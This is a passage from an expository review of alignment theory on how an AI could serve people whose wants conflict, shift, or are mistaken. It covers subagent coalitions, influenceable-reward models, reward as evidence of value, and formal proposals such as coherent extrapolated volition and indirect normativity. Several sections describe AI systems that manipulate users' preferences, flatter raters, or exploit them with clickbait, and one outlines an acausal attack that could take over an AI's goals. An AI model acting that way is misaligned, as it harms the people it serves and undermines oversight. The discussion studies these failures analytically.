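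Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part gains by joining a coalition. They represent a part i by a probability distribution P_i over outcomes, which stands for both what it predicts and what it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. The coalition multiplies the distributions together, with weights β_i that add up to 1:

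$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Part i benefits if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]>\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

They prove that two parts that disagree can never both benefit when there are only two outcomes, because the coalition's probabilities always lie between those of the two parts. If both parts favour the same outcome, the coalition makes it less likely than the part that favours it more would, so that part loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, because the coalition makes each part's favoured outcome less likely than that part would.

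With three outcomes, both parts can gain. Suppose a woman has two parts with equal weights. One likes parties and the other likes sleep, but both like dinner with friends best.

| Evening | Party part | Sleep part | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 70% | 70% | 95.3% |
| Party | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.35% |
| Early night | 0.1% | 29.9% | 2.35% |

Each part's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53, because the coalition nearly always chooses the evening both parts like. If the parts drew lots each evening to decide which was in charge, each part's expected utility would fall to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that, in this model, drawing lots can never help some parts without harming others.

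The theory was designed for neural networks, which are trained to give high probabilities to the right text. Treating the prediction of an outcome as favouring it is less natural for people, since the man may be sure he will play until two and wish he wouldn't. Also, for some sets of parts, no choice of weights benefits every part. Even a coalition that is good for the party part as a whole may be bad for a smaller part within it.

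None of this determines which part an AI should serve. An AI that acts only when no part objects avoids taking sides, but it leaves the man playing his game. An AI that does what he asks at noon sides with the part of him that speaks then. Helping the parts bargain seems fairer, but someone still has to decide which parts get a say and how much weight each has. For example, a smoker may not want her craving to have any weight, even though it is also a part of her.

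### Trusting a later self

The man's two parts also control him at different times. At noon he wants to be asleep by eleven, but he makes the choice at eleven, with the phone in his hand. At noon he can try to influence that choice, but he can't make it in advance.

This is robust delegation again, with his later self as the successor. Everyone has to delegate this way. A driver who plans a route through a strange city doesn't plan each turn of the wheel, because she trusts her later self to manage. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents who trust their future selves for no good reason may put a task off forever, since they can always do it later. The man may have put off going to bed early for several years because each night he planned to start the next day.

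A woman who orders wine at a party because she wants to be less inhibited for the evening is deliberately leaving decisions to her drunk self. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* suggests that at a higher level she wants to make uninhibited decisions, at least for a while and in a setting like a party. If so, an AI that ignores everything she says while drunk also overrides what she wanted when sober.

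She presumably delegated only some decisions to her drunk self, though. She wanted to dance and talk to strangers, not to drive home, so an AI could help her find the dance floor while she is drunk and still refuse to start the car. Respecting these limits resolves many cases, but she may still wake up regretting the dancing, even though she had wanted her drunk self to dance.

A precommitment reverses her situation, because the earlier self tries to restrict the later one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

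If Alice is just hungry, this is the kind of request she wanted the AI to refuse. If her doctors have cured her, the commitment no longer has a purpose, and her earlier self would probably have released her from it. The case is hardest if she is still ill but now cares more about enjoying her food than about living longer. Her earlier self may have wanted to prevent that change. Ngo's post *Coalitional agency* refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of agents have reason to protect their goals from change. This explains why the earlier Alice would want to bind her later self, but it doesn't show that she has the right to.

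If an AI always released Alice from a commitment when she asked, she couldn't bind herself, and she may value being able to. The AI could make her wait a day before releasing her, which would block a passing impulse about lunch but still allow a lasting change of mind about her life. But a slow drift that she never noticed would outlast the wait just as a considered change would.

Other people can also change what someone wants, because they can partly tell what that person is thinking. According to *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, it is hard to lie to people who can see your face and hear your voice, so the easiest way to deceive them is to deceive yourself first. Someone who joins a firm where everyone admires long hours may pretend to admire them at first and really admire them a year later.

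An AI could ask whether she would still admire long hours if her colleagues no longer did. But this test would also exclude much of what people learn from their parents, possibly including honesty. It doesn't settle the drinker's case either, because social pressure helped produce her regret, and her friends may have influenced her desire to drink just as much.

### When the AI can change the person

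So far the AI has only had to respond to people's changes, but it can also cause them. Carroll and colleagues model this with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The reward function R_θ gives the score that someone in state of mind θ would give to each step. The transition rule T gives the probability of each next state of the world and state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action. The AI can therefore change both the world and how the person would score each step.

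If one way of behaving is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, the AI should presumably choose it. "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls the situation normatively ambiguous if there is no such behavior. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and gives the first a score of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will start showing him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead.

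Most people would say the original Bob is right. Suppose instead that the AI plays him difficult music that he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, yet we might well think the AI has done him a favour. So, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify which influence is good.

They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores count. We can apply all eight to the drinker. Her night has three stages, at eight o'clock, at eleven, and the next morning. Suppose she would give each stage of a night of drinking a score of 4 at eight o'clock, 10 when drunk, and −6 when hung over. Whatever state she is in, she would give a sober night 0. The AI can order the wine or do nothing, in which case she stays sober. If it orders the wine, it can also give her more at dawn, so that she is still drunk in the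 morning.

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self scores her own stage | Orders wine, and more at dawn: 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 |
| Final reward | The last self scores the whole night | Orders wine, and more at dawn: 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Initial reward | The first self scores the whole night | Orders wine: 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have been without the AI | Orders wine, if she would have stayed keen on it: 12 |
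| Constrained real-time reward | Each self scores her own stage, but the AI may not change how her wants develop | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self scores only the present stage | Orders wine at eight: 4 |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self must do at least as well as without the AI | Does nothing |

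The wine at dawn shows why real-time and final reward are dangerous. Without the wine, the night would score 4 + 10 − 6 = 8 in real time and −18 according to her final self, so the AI uses it to prevent her from becoming the person who would object. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of DR-MDPs with two reward functions, an AI that maximises real-time reward will always influence the person if it looks far enough ahead and her average score would be higher after the change. They think final reward resembles how chatbots are usually trained, where people judge an answer after reading it and the chatbot can gain by flattering them.

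An AI that maximizes initial reward has no direct reason to make the drinker easier to please, but it can lock her into what she wanted at the start. If she feels tired at eleven and wants to go home, the AI still goes by her wish at eight o'clock to stay. It can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants more than anything to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that serves this ambition will turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him to write long after he wishes it would stop.

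Natural shifts reward partly allows for people changing their minds, but it doesn't let the AI help them change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It would also lead the AI to make this man a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Myopic reward removes any motive to plan for a more easily satisfied person, but an AI can exploit someone in a single step. A website that looks only one step ahead shows its users clickbait, even though they come to trust it less. Privileged reward works if somebody picks the right self, but it was supposed to determine which self is right.

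Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these faults by being very cautious. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") lets the AI influence someone only if, in every state of mind she could reach, she would consider herself no worse off than if the AI had done nothing. It picks an option that can't be improved on for one possible self without making another worse off. In Bob's case, it allows the AI only to do nothing. It works like a veto committee made up of possible selves instead of parts, and it gets stuck in the same way.

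What it allows also depends on what would happen without the AI. If the drinker's friends are going to bring her wine anyway, she will get drunk even if the AI does nothing. The AI could then bring her water and book her a taxi, if she would be grateful at eight, at eleven and the next morning. It still couldn't hide the wine, because she would object at eight.

These simple examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each one changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the disagreement remains even when nobody is uncertain about what anyone wants. But Carroll's later experiments with simulated users suggest that an AI doesn't need a model of how people's wants change in order to exploit them.

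### Which changes she would endorse

Another possible rule would allow only changes that the person endorses. The DR-MDP can't express this rule directly, because its reward functions score what happens, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that letting people score such changes might better capture personal autonomy.

In the drinker's case, the rule works better than serving the present self. At eight o'clock she would approve of being drunk until midnight but not at breakfast, so the AI orders the wine and doesn't bring more at dawn. It also refuses her request to drive home, because she would have ruled that out in advance.

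But someone has to decide when she must approve. If approving beforehand is enough, the AI orders the wine every Friday and she regrets it every Saturday. If she must also approve afterwards, the AI never orders any, and every self has a veto again. Approval beforehand seems good enough for a single evening, because she can refuse next time. It is much less convincing for a change she can't reverse, such as becoming addicted, because the self who approved will never get to decide again.

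Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI should protect this ability to choose again, meaning people's long-term control over their lives, separately from what they currently want. They also propose hard limits on how much AI systems may influence people's values. On this view, an addiction does far more harm than one drunken evening. But the AI would increasingly have to judge for itself whether someone was losing control, and it might overrule them on that basis.

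Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive rule, but they are cautiously optimistic. People mostly do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wants change, even without a theory. On Wednesday, when the drinker is neither looking forward to a party nor hung over, a friend might ask her what she would like him to do on Friday. An AI could do the same. She may be better placed to answer then than at any other time in the week, though she could still give the answer she thinks a sensible person would give.

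## How people can be wrong about what they want

Even on a calm Wednesday, the drinker may be wrong when she tells her friend what she wants. Suppose she says that she wants to spend Friday dancing, goes to the party sober, dances for an hour and is bored. On Saturday she says, "I thought I wanted that, but I didn't." People say this about jobs, holidays and marriages, and it is easy to understand. But it implies that she had a false belief about her own wants. A belief about Paris is false if Paris isn't the way the belief describes it, but it is less obvious what makes a belief about one's own wants false.

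The dancer's mistake is different from that of the chess player, who knew what she wanted but chose a bad way to get it. The dancer hasn't changed her mind either, or she would have said "I used to want that". We can't correct her by looking at her words or choices, because she said she wanted to dance and then went dancing.

### Reward as evidence

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that a person has a map of her own values, much like her mental map of a city, and revises it as evidence comes in. They use "values" to mean whatever this map represents, which may differ from what she says she wants, what she chooses, and what gives her pleasure at the moment.

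It is hard to say what could count as evidence about what someone wants. Philosophers have long argued that facts about how the world is don't imply how it ought to be. An agent could want anything, whatever its surroundings are like, so the dancer can't tell from the volume of the music or the number of guests whether she values parties. Yet she learned something about what she values by going to one, so she seems to have gotten some kind of evidence about an "ought" from an "is".

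Wentworth and Lorell propose that our evidence about what we value is reward, the brain signals that we feel as pleasure, disgust or relief and that reinforce what we do. They suggest that the brain models these signals as noisy effects of how much a person values the things around her. Her values are whatever this model treats as the causes of reward. An hour of boredom while dancing is then evidence that she doesn't value dancing, just as wet pavement is evidence of rain.

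In one example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it, so he raises his estimate of how much he values it. Then he learns that he is eating ant larvae, imagines them squirming, and lowers the estimate. When someone tells him the dish is very healthy, he raises it again. He feels nothing this time, but he already believes he values health, so a fact about nutrition is enough to change his estimate.

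The account bridges the gap by assuming that reward is evidence of value. This assumption serves the same purpose as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say any observer of a person needs, except that it is built into the brain. The account explains how the dancer could find out what she values, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to value it.

### A month in a new job

Suppose a woman leaves an accounts office to become a teacher, and is 80% sure that she values teaching. She expects 60% of her days to feel good if she does and 40% if she doesn't. In her first month, 7 of the 20 working days feel good and 13 feel bad. The odds that she values teaching are then

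$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{7}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{13}\approx 0.35$$

which is a probability of about 26%. She might reasonably say that she had thought she wanted to teach.

But suppose she remembers that builders were drilling outside her classroom on 10 of the 13 bad days, and that she would have felt bad on those days in any job. Those days are then not evidence either way, leaving 7 good days and 3 bad ones. The odds become 4 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 20, or a probability of 95%. Statisticians call this explaining away. Both calculations use the same feelings and differ only in what she thinks caused them.

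The calculation probably overstates the evidence by treating each day as separate. If one quarrel with a colleague spoiled a whole week, those five bad days should count for little more than one. She also needs a rough idea of how often she would enjoy a job she didn't value. She can learn that only from other jobs, and she would have to work out whether she valued those too.

### Learning about Harry Potter

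It is still unclear what the 95% is a probability of. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to a fictional character. A reader can discover new things about Harry Potter, be wrong about him, and predict what he will do in the next book, even though he doesn't exist. They also imagine a television showing a computer-generated object, which they call a squirgle. The squirgle exists only in the pictures, but thinking of the pictures as showing a single object makes them much easier to predict.

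In this comparison, the reward signals correspond to the screen. A person's values are real to the extent that we can describe her reward signals compactly as the product of one consistent set of values. This is less demanding than Jessica Taylor's view, which requires some optimiser in the brain to pursue what the person values. Wentworth and Lorell accept that whether human reward signals can be described this way is an empirical question. If they can't, a sceptic who says that people have no values to be wrong about is right.

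The dancer's remark is true if the values that best explain her rewards on both Wednesday and Friday give dancing little weight. If her rewards had really changed, we would need one set of values to explain the earlier signals and another to explain the later ones, as when one squirgle turns into a different one. Wentworth and Lorell think this happens when people grow old or have children. By contrast, a man who thinks he values power may find that he is squeamish about stepping on other people to get it. If he would always have felt that way, he has only learned something about the values he already had, like someone noticing a patch that was already on the squirgle.

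A reader raised the case of rats that dislike very salty food until they are short of salt, and then like it. It seems odd to say their values have changed when they could have valued a steady salt level all along. The reply was to choose the description that better compresses the rat's behavior. "Dislikes salt until Tuesday and likes it afterwards" fits the behavior so far, but "likes whatever keeps its salt level steady" is about as short and also predicts what the rat will do once it has recovered from the shortage.

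### Heroin as a broken screen

If the left half of the television turns blue, we assume that the set is faulty, not that the squirgle has changed, because televisions often fail that way. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to a drug rush. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that she values taking heroin. She knows that the drug acts directly on the brain and gives nearly everyone a rush, so her chance of feeling one is 99% whether she values taking it or not. The rush is therefore no evidence that she values it, and her estimate stays at 5% after she feels one.

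Someone who didn't know how the drug worked might think that an activity she values has a 50% chance of producing such joy, and that one she doesn't value has a 0.1% chance. Feeling that joy while dancing would raise her estimate that she values dancing from 5% to 96%. If a stranger had drugged the dancer's water, she might have gone home convinced that she loved dancing.

This also gives a person no reason to seek the drug in advance, if she plans by her estimate of what she values. Heroin would raise her reward without getting her anything she values, just as the delusion box would. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had earlier proposed an idealised agent of this kind, called "value reinforcement learning", mainly to prevent wireheading.

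It isn't always clear which signals are faulty. One reader described loving to sing but finding it meaningless when ill. We can say that he values singing and that illness interferes with the signal, or that he values singing only while healthy. Both descriptions fit everything he has felt. Wentworth answered that some uncertainty of this kind often remains about latent variables. If temperature is a variable in a statistical model of the speeds of a gas's molecules, even someone who knew every speed couldn't infer the temperature exactly, though temperature is still a useful concept. Two people with the same rewards might therefore disagree forever about their values because they started with different assumptions.

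The uncertainty about drugs may be larger than the tiny uncertainty about temperature. Wentworth and Lorell count a lasting change in the body, such as pregnancy, as a change in values, and a rush that lasts an hour as interference. But a man who has taken heroin daily for ten years has also had a lasting change, so the most compact description of his rewards might well be that he values heroin.

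### The sadist and the woman who sets her own rewards

Suppose a man feels pleasure whenever he hurts someone, but rejects that feeling and avoids hurting people. If reward is evidence of value, his pleasure seems to show that he values hurting people. Wentworth and Lorell reply that he can explain the pleasure away, for instance by concluding that he was born with this response. The more certain he is of that, the less his pleasure indicates that he values other people's pain.

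Explaining the pleasure away only returns him to what he believed before he felt it. To conclude that he doesn't value cruelty, he needs other evidence, such as his distress when he thinks about his victims. And if being inborn were enough to dismiss a response, it would also be enough to dismiss a mother's delight in her baby, which is probably inborn too. Yet few people would say that she doesn't really value the child.

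The reader who raised the case suggested instead that hurting people might be one of the man's values, which he trades off against others. If he also values people's safety, and values it more, an AI serving him might offer him a realistic game with no victims. The AI would have no reason to offer the game if he didn't value hurting people at all.

In another thought experiment, a woman loses this evidence altogether because her brain stops producing reward signals. Someone gives her a device for programming new ones. She could restore her pleasure in solving puzzles or give herself a passion for stamps. The new signals can hardly be evidence of what she valued beforehand. Most of us would think she still has values while the signals are off, and that she should use those values to decide what to program.

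Wentworth compares the woman to a company that stores its customers' messages in a database and keeps a copy in a faster but less reliable store. If the database fails, the company can rebuild it from the copy, but in normal times the database still determines which messages exist. Similarly, she remembers roughly what she valued and can rebuild her rewards from that. He adds that a mind that had never had any rewards would have no reason to prefer one setting to another.

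This seems right about why she would restore her old rewards, but it also has the strange implication that restoring them could make a false belief true. Suppose she had always believed that she loved opera, though it had always bored her. If she programs the device from her beliefs, opera will now delight her. A company that restored a garbled message, by contrast, would still have the wrong message.

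### The alarm clock and the itchy nose

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain learns what to pursue, thinks this account describes people's desires but not their values. He imagines a man groaning in bed after his alarm goes off, who will probably miss his train and have to walk to work in cold rain. If asked, the man would say that staying in bed doesn't fit his values. But he isn't staying there by accident, so he must have some desire to stay.

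Byrnes's second example is an itchy nose. Most people would say they want to scratch it, but hardly anyone would say they value scratching it. According to Byrnes, we call something a value only if we also like the idea of ourselves pursuing it. The man likes the feel of the pillow but dislikes the idea of himself as someone still in bed. A person who values having children likes both the prospect of children and the idea of being a parent. Byrnes would be content for an AI to stop his nose from itching, but if he wanted children, he wouldn't accept an AI solving the problem by removing that wish.

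Wentworth replied that scratching the nose is a value, though a very small one, and that an AI serving the person should relieve the itch if nothing else is at stake. He thinks desires follow immediate reward, while values are the person's best guess about what lies upstream of that reward. If she values something, both the thing and the idea of herself pursuing it should be rewarding. If only one is, she has reason to suspect that the reward comes from something other than her values. Byrnes's criterion would then be useful evidence about values rather than part of their definition.

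But Wentworth did change his mind on a related point. He had assumed that a person's estimates of her values directly control what she does. The man in bed knows perfectly well, while he lies there, that he is acting against his values, so something else must control his behaviour from moment to moment. The account therefore needs a further part to explain what people do. It has the same gap with heroin, since many people who know exactly how the drug works go on taking it. (Another reader thought the man simply has two conflicting values, comfort and punctuality, which would make this a dispute between subagents.)

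Byrnes also questions Wentworth and Lorell's explanation of why people disown a drug rush. After the same rush, one person says the drug is awesome and another says it has hijacked her brain. Wentworth and Lorell would say the second person has worked out that the signal is unreliable. Byrnes thinks she may call it unreliable because she dislikes the idea of herself as a drug user, perhaps due to what her friends would think. His view gets some support from coffee, since most people know that caffeine acts on the brain, yet few say it gives them a false impression of what they value.

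He also doubts that there is a fact about our values for our beliefs to converge on. People's desires might keep shifting for the rest of their lives, whereas "learning about" something usually implies that there is a fact to learn.

### Wants without a fixed object

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, someone with sensible starting assumptions and a full record of a person's rewards could work out most of what that person values, though they don't claim that the brain stores these values anywhere. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also works on alignment, describes human wanting in a way that makes it much less likely that anyone could work out a person's values like this.

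In *Human wanting* (2023), Benson-Tilsen lists what we expect of someone who wants something deeply. She will use new skills to bring it about, interpret it sensibly if it is vague, and not swap it for something else at the last minute. She will also try to stay this way as she learns and changes. He doubts that any one thing in a human has all these features. He then goes through dozens of ways human wants differ from each other.

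Some of his cases fit Wentworth and Lorell's account well, such as the child who longs for a toy and drops it after a minute. Others don't, such as the person who feels drawn to a subculture before she has any clear idea of what it is, or the one who wants to express herself through art and has to decide what "express" and "herself" mean as she goes along. If the artist gives up painting after a year, she may not have been wrong at the start, because it may not yet have been settled whether painting was what she wanted. A reader of Wentworth's work similarly suggested that "I thought I wanted that, but I didn't" often means that the speaker hadn't yet worked out whether she wanted the thing, and now has.

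*Ah Motiva 2* (2025), also by Benson-Tilsen, argues that a value consists of many parts of the mind working together, so no single part contains it. For example, a woman who values a friend spots him in a crowd more easily than she would an acquaintance. She has skills that she uses best in his company, and using them when he isn't there makes her miss him. These habits maintain the friendship and can revive it when the two drift apart. If she lost them all and kept only a warm feeling on seeing his face, the feeling would probably fade. Even valuing blueberries depends on knowing what they are, which depends in turn on how she has learned to see them and pick them up.

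A supporter of Wentworth and Lorell could accept all this. Temperature depends on a vast number of molecules, but we can still give it as one figure. "She values her friend" might likewise be a compact description of rewards that come from all over her brain.

Open-ended wants are harder to fit in. Benson-Tilsen's example is someone who values parliamentary government. She wants a parliament to debate and decide questions like budgets and laws, including questions nobody has thought of yet, but that doesn't mean she wants any particular budget or law. To write down in advance which outcomes she prefers, we might have to simulate all the debates.

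People can also create a value by interpreting themselves. Benson-Tilsen imagines a person who has used her voice only for talking, then concludes that God gave it to her so that she could sing. She would probably say she had discovered her purpose, but her conclusion partly created the value of singing, and a record of her earlier rewards might not contain it. Because people's wants are provisional in these ways, Benson-Tilsen thinks an AI serving them has to remain open to correction in every respect.

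### Values in the questions people ask

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives a different argument that reward leaves out part of what people value. She gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer sees any significance in keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings agree with her beliefs. But she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset, and when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" Her lunches would be different if she asked "spicy or not?" instead.

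Nobody can compare every possible lunch, so a planner has to divide the possibilities into a manageable number of options and outcomes. In reinforcement learning, this division is called the state space. For a robot that has to find its way through hedge mazes, an engineer can choose the best division c by calculating

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c)$$

where VOR stands for value of representation, U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with that division, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only walks through the maze needs just a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its state space. Here the division merely reflects the reward, because the engineer derived it from the reward.

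The way people divide up possibilities can also depend on their language, their upbringing and, as in Masha's case, values they have given up. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is also when French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz concludes that the way people divide up possibilities is part of what they value and doesn't only reflect their rewards. On this view, Masha is ambivalent about her old religion, not just slow to update her habits.

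The experiment shows that divisions can come from something other than current rewards, but not that they are values, since nobody supposes that French speakers care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz also says she couldn't find any study of whether people's former values survive in the way they divide possibilities. Wentworth and Lorell would presumably say that if Masha feels nothing when she mixes meat and dairy, she no longer values keeping them apart, and that her question is a leftover habit.

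Aronowitz's argument is more persuasive about Hamza, who always picks the option that he thinks is best for birds. He needs new windows, and asks himself whether to buy single or double glazing. To put made-up numbers on her example, suppose that plain windows kill 10 birds a year with single glazing and 8 with double, and that a visible coating reduces these to 2 and 1. If nine windows in ten are plain, choosing double glazing leads to 7.3 deaths a year on average. If he had instead asked himself whether to buy coated or plain windows, and let the shop pick the glazing at random, the average would have been 1.5.

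Hamza knows about coatings but doesn't think to use them when he plans. If this happened once, we would call it an oversight. If he never took birds into account when dividing up his options, we might start to doubt how much he cared about them, since paying attention to something is part of caring about it. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent. He could become consistent either by asking better questions or by admitting that birds matter less to him than he thought.

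Aronowitz also describes the reverse case, in which Zaid doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does, and picks up his brother's habit of sorting windows by how safe they are for birds. She thinks Zaid now has some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better to have values that fit together, though she isn't sure readers will find this intuitive. If she is right, an AI that listed every window in order of bird safety could give Zaid the same reason without arguing that he should care about birds.

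## Attempts at a complete definition

Since people can be wrong about what they want, an AI might do better to serve what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, proposed this in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that serves Fred's volition gives him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known.

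Yudkowsky's full version covers all of humanity, as people would be if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI acts on the wishes these people would share and holds back where they would disagree. He described this in ordinary English, and an engineer couldn't program it as written.

Four later proposals are attempts to derive a utility function from a physical human by definite steps. They are forms of indirect normativity, which *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. According to *Formal alignment*, a formal goal is attractive because there is an objective answer to whether maximising it would turn out well, however capable the AI is.

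### A simulated person in an ideal room

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

In outline, the engineer first records a person in as much detail as possible. The record D lists what she perceived, x₁, x₂ and so on, and how she responded each time, y₁, y₂ and so on. He then considers every program p that would have responded as she did, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length |p|:

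$$P(p\mid D)\propto 2^{-|p|}\quad\text{if } p(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every } i$$

Next he imagines such a program, which stands for the person, in an ideal setting. She has a pleasant room, all the time she wants, an unlimited computer and other simulated people to talk to. When she has finished thinking, she writes down a utility function U_p. If different programs would write down different functions, the AI can use their weighted average:

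$$U(w)=\sum_p P(p\mid D)\,U_p(w)$$

An AI could reason about what the person in the room would write without anyone running the simulation, just as we can reason about the trillionth digit of π without calculating it. Long before it knew what she would decide about art, it could be confident that she wouldn't want everyone dead.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* uses the same idea. It defines U(w) as how good someone would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and asks for the action a that maximises

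$$\mathbb{E}[U(w)\mid do(a)]$$

It also points out that we haven't said how to interpret "do(a)", and argues that people can delegate this question to an AI too. The engineer then wouldn't have to work out what it means to say that the woman ordering risotto could have ordered soup.

The proposal also avoids having to separate wants from mistakes in the recorded behaviour. The chess player who lost her queen can replay the game in the room, see the mate in two, and write down that she wanted to win. The theorem about planners and rewards still applies to the record, but the engineer gets past it by choosing the normative assumption that people want what they would say they want after thinking in the room.

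Most of the problems arise earlier, with the programs that fit the record. If the record consists of typing, the best program may include a keyboard and a cat. A recording made inside her brain would exclude the cat, but the program might then include the recording equipment's faults. It isn't clear what such a program would do in an imaginary room without that equipment.

Worse, some short programs simulate whole universes, and the inhabitants may know that an AI somewhere relies on programs like theirs. They could run a copy of the woman that matches her record exactly and then writes down a utility function that suits them. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the correct one, it would have 1,024 times the weight. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls this "Christiano's acausal attack" because the attackers influence the AI without physical contact.

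A reply to *An argument against indirect normativity* discusses a related worry, that a distant attacker might take over the AI by blackmail. The reply accepts that nobody yet knows how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail. But it says many kinds of AI design face this danger, whether or not they define their goals indirectly, so the danger isn't a reason to prefer some other definition of what people want.

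Christiano later turned to methods that could train real systems. People who write about newer proposals still compare them with his 2012 definition, partly because it assumes little about ethics and leaves ethical questions to the hypothetical person it describes.

### A decision algorithm in the brain

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) looks at how the brain works instead of recording what it does. June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The remaining problem is roughly Lewis's problem about Karl.

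The AI starts by considering decision algorithms, which contain beliefs, preferences and rules for revising them. A candidate must be isomorphic to the brain's causal processes. This means that its states correspond to states of the brain, and whenever one state of the algorithm leads to another, the corresponding brain state causes the next. Among the algorithms that pass, the AI selects the one that best compresses the brain's behaviour. In the standard way of measuring compression, it looks for an algorithm A that makes

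$$L(A)+L(B\mid A)$$

as small as possible, where L(A) is the length of the algorithm in bits and L(B | A) is the number of extra bits needed to describe the behaviour B once we have A. Like Lewis, Ku also asks for a charitable interpretation.

Compression alone would favour a program that reproduces the dieter's behaviour but describes her as having no wants, so the causal condition has to exclude that program. The two versions of Alice at the poker table show why this might work, since they make the same call but different algorithms match their brains.

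The next step gives the algorithm's symbols meaning. Ku thinks the simplest systems with beliefs refer only to their own sensory states. More complicated ideas come from combining references to these states through logic and cause and effect. "Tree" might then mean whatever causes a certain pattern of sensations, which gives the AI a way to find what the word refers to in a better model of the world.

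A man who believes in ghosts is a test case for this account. If "the ghost" means whatever makes the knocking sounds in the attic, it refers to the heating pipes, but if it means a dead grandmother who makes the sounds, it refers to nothing. Which of these he means depends on how his brain's algorithm would respond to learning about the pipes, so under this theory the AI can at least examine that algorithm for the answer.

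Finally, the AI considers higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer or how to decide. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want one. Ku's AI works out what follows from the standards the smoker uses to decide what to value, and these count against her craving. It then combines different people's results with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many rankings of outcomes into one.

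In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a questioner pointed out that that rule only ranks outcomes, so the AI can't use it to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The umbrella example had the same gap. Ku agreed that people's preferences would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes.

The other problem is that the compromise depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we measure the disagreement between two people by counting the pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite orders. If Ann prefers a park to a car park and Ben prefers the reverse, they disagree about one pair. If we distinguish car parks with white lines from car parks with yellow lines, they disagree about two pairs, though their dispute hasn't changed. Ku's initial version takes the list of outcomes as given, perhaps from an oracle or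 from the AI's own world-model, so it doesn't resolve this problem.

Another commenter doubted that people's deepest standards determine much of their morality. People may get most of their moral views from status games with those around them, and some of these games reward a person for refusing to think further. An AI that followed such a person's higher-order preferences would protect her views from the reflection that might improve them.

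Ku accepts that a theory of ethics written into an AI may be brittle. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, Ku suggests that the AI could check whether the programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought", and ideally correct the theory if it doesn't. Ku doesn't think choosing a good person and trusting her judgment is a real alternative, because even history's most virtuous people look seriously flawed in hindsight.

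Ku has written the theory as a computer program. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete model of a brain, so nobody can run it on a human. One enthusiastic commenter was confident that a version with heuristic models could follow, but finding those models may be most of the difficulty.

### The user among the world's programs

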